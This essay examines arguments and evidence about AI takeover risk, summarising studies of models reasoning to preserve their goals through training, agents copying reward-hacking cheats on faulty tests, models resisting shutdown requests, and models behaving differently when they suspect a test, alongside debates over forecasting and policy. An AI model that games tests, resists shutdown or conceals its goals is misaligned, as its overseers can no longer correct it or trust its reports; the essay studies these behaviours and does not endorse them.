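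A misaligned system could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals, and pursue them afterwards. GLM-5.3, however, seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. The transcripts are therefore evidence that a current model can reason about preserving its goals, which is one part of that scenario, but not that training gives models bad goals to protect. The behaviour also occurred only occasionally, and a model that reasons about its future training may have little power to influence it.

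The finding is also relevant to the assumption that goals are spread at random. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from training in which the model learned to think about what would earn a reward. If so, training made the habit more common, which counting possible goals would not have predicted.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures. A calculation with invented numbers shows why measurements would be more useful than a count of the traits a model might have. If a trait appears in 1% of a model's attempts at a task, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.5, it appears in about 37% of attempts after ten rounds. If each round multiplies the odds by 0.9 instead, it appears in about 0.35%. Neither figure depends on how many other traits the model might have had.

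### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many models of AI risk contain a single agent, and people who test AI systems usually test them one at a time. Adding up the results for a group is simple if the agents are independent, meaning that one agent's misbehaviour doesn't make another's more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

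Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so honest, correct code would fail that test. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

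If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, a team would have about one cheater on average, and fewer than one team in 100 would have more than four. But if one agent's cheating is accepted into the record and 94% of the team then cheat, the next round has about 15 cheaters. A developer who had tested only single agents would badly underestimate how many agents in the team would cheat.

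Vaid then changed the label but not the code. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. So approval makes cheating spread faster, but some agents copy a working method even when they know a reviewer has rejected it.

Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept this share to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and agents without one 2%, although some of this gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on.

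The habit of cheating didn't last well. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. EleutherAI's simulation assumes that misbehaviour reproduces itself in later AI systems. Vaid's results make some spread more plausible, but the models' weights never changed, so the results don't show that the spread would carry over to a new generation of models.

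### From small cases to catastrophic ones

A model that avoids a shutdown notice to finish math problems is very different from one that would let humanity lose control. Thorstad accepts that Schlatter and colleagues' results give some support to the claim that leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. But he gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from them: the models weren't doing anything harmful; the results come from one study of one task; most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety; and clearer instructions weakened the effect.

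ShutdownMod partly addresses the objection about a single task, since models failed to stop in three settings, though all involved programming. The objection about Grok 4 holds only when the instructions mention shutdown, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted just as readily when the instructions didn't mention it. The most serious problem is the absence of harm, which none of the later experiments resolves.

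Higher stakes could make a system more or less likely to stop when asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system assigns a value of 10 to finishing a task and −20 to defying a request to stop. It would stop when asked. If finishing were worth 1,000, it would carry on despite the same −20. But if carrying on would also harm people, and the system valued avoiding that harm at 5,000, it would stop again. Testing the system in the first case wouldn't show what it would do in the other two.

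Researchers could learn more by varying the stakes than by repeating the lowest-stakes case. They could send the same request during simulated tasks that threatened to delete a file, wipe a company's records or cut power to a hospital. If compliance rose steeply with the harm, or fell as the task became more valuable, a model's response during a maths quiz would be a poor guide to its response when more was at stake. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to the most extreme cases, and the models might not treat the hospital as real.

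In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for simulated situations in which leading models behave badly. They say that how much such a case should change our view of real risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. These staged cases show how real systems could fail, but the frequency of such failures is hard to interpret because the researchers went looking for them.

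### What a null result is worth

The same search can make a model look too safe, because researchers may have tailored a situation to one model's weaknesses and missed another's. Small samples can also hide misbehaviour. Lynch and colleagues ran each situation 20 times per model, and by their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in those runs could still misbehave up to 16% of the time. By the same method, the limit for Rajamanoharan and Nanda's 1,000 runs without resistance is about 0.4%, but only for that maths task with those instructions.

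A null result is more informative when the researcher can rule out uninteresting explanations for it, such as the model not noticing that it could misbehave. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted. It reported the faulty test every time, so it had evidently understood the problem.

It is harder to rule out that a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI found that some models reasoned so elaborately about a task's purpose that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. After the shutdown request, the average estimate was about 95% or higher for the two benchmarks but 79% for the tests built from real conversations, close to the 81%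 for transcripts of genuine use. Tests built from real conversations are therefore harder to recognise, at least for these judges.

How much this matters depends on how often a dangerous system would give itself away. Suppose that someone has a 20% credence that a model would resist shutdown when it mattered, and that a harmless model always passes the test:

| Chance that a dangerous model fails the test | Credence that the model is dangerous after it passes |
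|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 5% | 19% |

A model that resists out of carelessness or eagerness to finish belongs near the top of the table, so a pass is strong evidence against that kind of resistance. A pass is weaker evidence against a model that hides its intentions, which belongs near the bottom. The takeover argument is mostly about models that hide their intentions, so a long run of passes should reassure people more about ordinary accidents than about takeover.

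People who expect takeover can't treat every failed test as evidence for their view while dismissing every passed test as deception. If a dangerous model would almost never fail a test, failures by today's models, like passes, are poor evidence about dangerous models. Before running a test, both sides should state how often they think a dangerous model would fail it and how often a harmless one would.

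## Which demands for a model could be met

Sceptics have asked the people who worry about takeover for an explicit model, a test of that model against data, a proof that takeover will happen, and a probability based on similar cases. They have also asked for no action until some of this exists. Researchers have built explicit models, but some of the other demands are impossible to meet.

### An explicit model

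Carlsmith's six steps, the two models of research automation and EleutherAI's equations all meet Cowen's modest demand, because their assumptions are explicit and other people have got different answers by changing the numbers.

It may not be enough for Cowen. Earlier in 2023 he had complained of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes that post at length in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The complaint is hard to reconcile with a request for a model, because writing assumptions down makes an argument longer. But it is fair if only one community uses the new concepts, since few outsiders will then check them.

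Optimists also leave a lot unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three-quarters of the guests' conclusions about AI depended on at least one unstated premise, and optimists gave slightly fewer premises than pessimists.

One of the optimists, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argued that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block manipulation the way a filter blocks spam. Suppose the assistant stops 99.9% of attempts and a person faces 2,000 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 86%. People accept this from spam filters because one bad message rarely does much harm. LeCun's argument therefore also has to assume that people could recover from a successful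 attack. This is one of his disagreements with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable.

### A test against data

One reply to Cowen asks what such a test would have looked like ten million years ago. Suppose someone had claimed that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Chimpanzees lived on a different continent, a sloth could have crushed one, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The claim could only have rested on speculative stories, perhaps about the invention of weapons. The great ground sloths did die out after people reached the Americas, and hunting was probably one of the causes. (Humans share an ancestor with chimpanzees rather than descending from them, but the reply works just as well with that ancestor.)

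The analogy is a good answer to anyone who finds the lack of data reassuring. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about AI itself in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe present technology rather than the future technology people are worried about.

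The analogy gives no reason to expect a takeover, because whoever chose the example knew how it ended. Someone could have told an equally speculative story about thousands of other pairs of animals, and nearly all of those stories would have been false. If one in 1,000 came true, we should give a 0.1% probability to a story with no other evidence behind it.

The sloths' situation also differs from ours. They couldn't raise a hunter in a laboratory, copy it a thousand times and see what it did. And a testable model of their extinction did eventually become possible. Suppose that the sloth population could grow by at most 3% a year and that hunters killed 5% of it. Each year would multiply the population by

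1.03 × 0.95 = 0.98

so it would halve about every 32 years, and a million sloths would be gone in a little over 600 years. An ecologist who measured both rates soon after the hunters arrived could have predicted the extinction centuries in advance. People might get a similar interval with AI if takeoff is slow. If it is fast, the data might arrive too late to use.

Before a takeover, researchers can test whether systems resist shutdown, and measure how often audits miss misbehaviour and how quickly software improves, but they can't test whether people would permanently lose control. A confident claim of safety can't be tested either, because nobody has data from a world in which people stayed in control of machines far more capable than themselves.

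### A proof

Few sceptics say outright that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it is real. Alexander considers this view as one possible reading of Cowen and compares it with how doctors reasoned early in the COVID pandemic. Because no study had yet shown that the virus spread between people, doctors said there was no evidence that it did, without asking for evidence that it didn't.

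Nobody can prove that a takeover will happen, because a theorem only shows what follows from its premises, and some of the premises would be about what companies build and how governments respond. Mathematicians can prove smaller things. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately gave up mathematical research for AI safety, as his fellow medallist Gowers describes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Tsimerman has since founded an institute to bring mathematicians into the field, but even he thinks a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term.

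Yampolskiy holds safety to the same standard of proof. According to Koçak and colleagues, he argues that controlling a superintelligence for ever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to run without bugs for a century or more, and a system that can modify itself could always store part of its code elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent guarantee, but the comparison overstates it, because the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion and no known law rules out software that never fails catastrophically. People also accept many things that nobody has proved safe, including aeroplanes. If neither side can prove its case, both have to argue about probabilities.

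### A probability with a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar cases that someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Alexander shows how easily people can pick the class that suits them. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone. But he says that in each of about a dozen cases where a more intelligent human-like species succeeded another, the newer species wiped out the older one.

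A standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of cases. The inventions then give 1/102, or about 1%, and the species give 13/14, or 93%. Someone who gives the species a tenth of the weight gets

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93% = 10%

and the answer depends almost entirely on that tenth. Both classes have flaws as well. Nobody would be around to count an invention that had killed everyone, and *Homo erectus* survived for hundreds of thousands of years alongside later human species.

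In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers at all. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities, as they already do by spending little time on the risk of alien invasion. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of motion. AI takeover has no past cases and no such laws, so any estimate rests on personal judgement. They think that putting a number on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

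Defenders of forecasting reply that giving numbers makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right. This works for questions that come up often, but badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. The chance of that outcome was 37% by the first forecaster's estimates and 90% by the second's, so even 100 results would favour the second by only about two and a half to one. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about very small probabilities are therefore well founded.

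A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible, but it excludes any policy that would be justified only if the risk were substantial, such as a halt to development. Someone who rules out a halt for this reason has assumed that the risk is below some level, without stating that level.

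The AI safety blog Planned Obsolescence takes the risk seriously but has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. It compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Strict rules of evidence make science slow, but they let people with different starting beliefs eventually agree. A government that relaxed them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. However, AI may change faster than scientists can study it under these rules.

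In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani set out a position between defending the status quo and expecting superintelligence to remake society. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI affects society, and they want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm. Their position doesn't require an estimate of the probability of takeover, but it does depend on institutions having time to adapt.

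### No action until there is a model

Alexander accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached the Earth, people would worry even though they didn't know what to expect. Listing 100 possible outcomes and giving each of them 1% wouldn't help, because anyone could make extinction look less likely by adding harmless reasons for aliens to visit.

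Cowen's argument is better than this summary of it. He says that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which things hold together, so people who discuss AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. If so, their pessimism is weak evidence. Suppose that someone starts with a credence of 5%, and that a persuasive argument for doom would turn up in 90% of the worlds where AI is dangerous and 80% of the worlds where it isn't. Hearing such an argument should raise the credence only to

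(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 5.6%

Cowen also thinks that society has already committed itself to developing AI, and has complained that his critics don't address competition from China. These points are about what people can do, and they could be correct even if the risk were high.

Neither point shows that the 5% should have been lower to begin with. Cowen is optimistic because fire and the printing press turned out well on the whole. That is an argument from a reference class, and someone who thinks the future is radically unpredictable can't put much weight on it. Alexander has a similar problem. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. But a person could be equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or leave the planet, and can't give 50% to all three, because at most one can happen. His own estimate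 of 33% for extinction has to rest on more than uncertainty.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner objects that he has heard this agnosticism before. Cowen had said that forecasts of AI progress made his head hurt, and the progress then came quickly. Many of the people who predicted it were building the systems and were also worried about controlling them. Their record is a good reason to take their forecasts of capability seriously, but it is weaker evidence for their forecasts of control, which nobody has been able to check against outcomes. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years and opposed a pause.

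On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane makes a stronger case for waiting. He argues that early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and people fixed the problems as they found them. Cochrane was talking about jobs and regulation, where people can see the damage and respond to it. His argument also applies to AI accidents that leave people able to repair the system, but not to a takeover, which by definition they couldn't reverse.

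Taken literally, a rule against acting until someone has tested a model of takeover against real takeovers would forbid acting until it was too late. A sceptic could propose a more workable rule: agree now on which measurements would justify costly action later. Aschenbrenner suggested a similar rule for AI companies. Independent auditors would examine each powerful new AI model, and a company would hold back any that could do catastrophic damage and had failed its safety checks. People could adopt that rule without agreeing on the probability of takeover, but they would have to trust the audits.

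Those who want to act earlier also need to estimate how much their actions would reduce the risk. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right, but nobody has shown that mathematicians could achieve that reduction.

### What Cowen says now

In August 2026, Cowen wrote that "Not much" could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. He has also signed a statement, along with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology executives, warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and displace many workers. The signatories want economists and policymakers to act now, before most of these effects appear in the data. Cowen therefore seems to accept much of the first two steps of Carlsmith's argument, and he doesn't always insist on waiting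 for evidence.

He now asks people worried about existential risk for trades more than for equations. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if the stock market falls below a set price, and keep the rest of their money invested. He says most bad scenarios would include a frightening stage when the puts would pay out before anyone died. Since hardly any of the worriers buy puts, he suspects they don't really expect things to be so bad.

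An example with invented numbers shows why someone worried about an AI takeover might not buy puts. Suppose that $10,000 of puts would pay $300,000 in a year when AI caused a crash. The buyer breaks even on average if the chance of such a crash is about 3.3% a year. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a takeover in the next decade, and thinks that half of all takeovers would cause a crash first, would estimate the chance of a crash from a coming takeover at about 0.5% a year. That person is seriously worried but has no reason to expect a profit. They might want the puts as insurance, which people often buy at an expected loss, but declining insurance doesn't show that they secretly believe all will be well. Cowen's challenge does apply to people who expect several alarming failures before a takeover and think that market prices don't reflect this risk.

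Yglesias adds that people who worry about AI mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and think it might also kill everyone, but the first belief matters more to an investor. He finds it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from ordinary optimism. Cowen says that holding shares is an easy bet because it brings normal returns even to someone whose views are wrong, so it doesn't test optimists' confidence in safety much either.

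### What would refute the risk

Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that the arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The two sides disagreed mainly about causes and the future, and seldom about present facts, so people can look for some of the evidence that would settle the matter. Three kinds of evidence would count heavily against the risk, though each would leave some questions unanswered.

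| Evidence | Route to takeover it would close | Routes it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a system accepts correction, with premises that people have checked | Takeover by that system, as long as the premises hold | Other systems, and the same system once a premise fails |
| Returns to research (r) below 1 when AI does the research | A sudden takeover after AI rapidly improves its own software | A slower takeover by systems that companies build with more chips |
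| Training that reliably produces harmless goals | Takeover by systems that acquired bad goals by accident | Developers who use other methods, and anyone who deliberately builds a system that seeks power |

The off-switch game shows what checking a proof would involve. In the main example, the robot defers to a person who makes the wrong decision less than 18% of the time. Researchers could measure how often supervisors make mistakes and stop relying on the proof if the rate got too high. They would have to keep measuring, because people probably make more mistakes as the robot's proposals become harder to understand. They would also have to check that the robot's beliefs were reasonable, which is harder.

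Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they can't rule out a software explosion. A convincing measurement would come from a company whose AI systems did nearly all of its research with a fixed supply of chips. If each doubling of efficiency then took longer than the last, a sudden takeoff from software alone would look much less likely. But by then the company would already have systems that could do its best researchers' work, so the most useful measurement might come uncomfortably late.

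Testing behaviour would be a slow way to establish that a system's goals are harmless. If a system never fails in n independent trials, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials. A tested theory of how training produces goals would be more useful. Researchers could train many systems on different mixtures of rewards, some of them deliberately flawed, and predict which goals each would acquire. A second team that didn't know the predictions would then try to identify each system's goals. If the predictions stayed accurate as the systems became more capable, sceptics would have strong evidence that developers could avoid dangerous goals.

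This third kind of evidence would probably lower the estimated risk the most, because it applies to both sudden and slow takeovers. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a sudden takeover by accidentally misaligned systems, 4% to a slow one, and 2% to everything else (these numbers are invented). Showing that r is below 1 would remove at most the first 4%, while showing that training produces harmless goals would remove up to 8% if all the leading developers used the same methods.

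### The comparison with climate models

Climate change, which Cowen named as a subject with proper models, is a useful comparison because those models took so long to develop. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm from carbon dioxide produced by human activity. According to Planned Obsolescence, this was about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus and 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

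The basic theory fits in one line:

total warming = direct warming / (1 − f)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air directly causes about 1.2°C of warming. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and f measures the strength of this and other feedbacks. The total warming is 2.4°C if f is 0.5, 3°C if f is 0.6 and 4°C if f is 0.7. Physicists can work out the direct effect from laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs radiation. Researchers estimate f from satellite data, the temperature record and evidence about the ice ages, and use simulations to work out how clouds, oceans and winds interact.

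Scientists could also test climate models long before the warming they worried about. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Later measurements found the pattern they had predicted. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA forecast a temporary cooling of about half a degree, and the planet then cooled by about that much.

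Takeover models have some counterparts to this. The returns to research, r, are like f in that both describe a feedback whose effect changes completely at a value of 1. But researchers have several independent ways to estimate f, and much less data on r. AI incidents could serve as small tests, as volcanic eruptions do for climate models. They would be less reliable, because an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas measuring carbon dioxide doesn't change how it absorbs radiation.

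The largest gap is that nobody has a measured law connecting how developers train a system with what it will try to do. Laboratory physics provides such a law for carbon dioxide and trapped heat. Without one for AI, simulating companies and governments in more detail would be like simulating winds and oceans in detail without knowing whether carbon dioxide traps heat.

Governments agreed on the first climate treaty in 1992 without precise climate models. The accepted range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was still 1.5 to 4.5°C, but any well-equipped laboratory could check the mechanism behind the warming. Planned Obsolescence doubts that the evidence on AI risk will become that solid in time, but hopes scientists will agree enough to justify serious technical standards, partly because AI could speed up the research.
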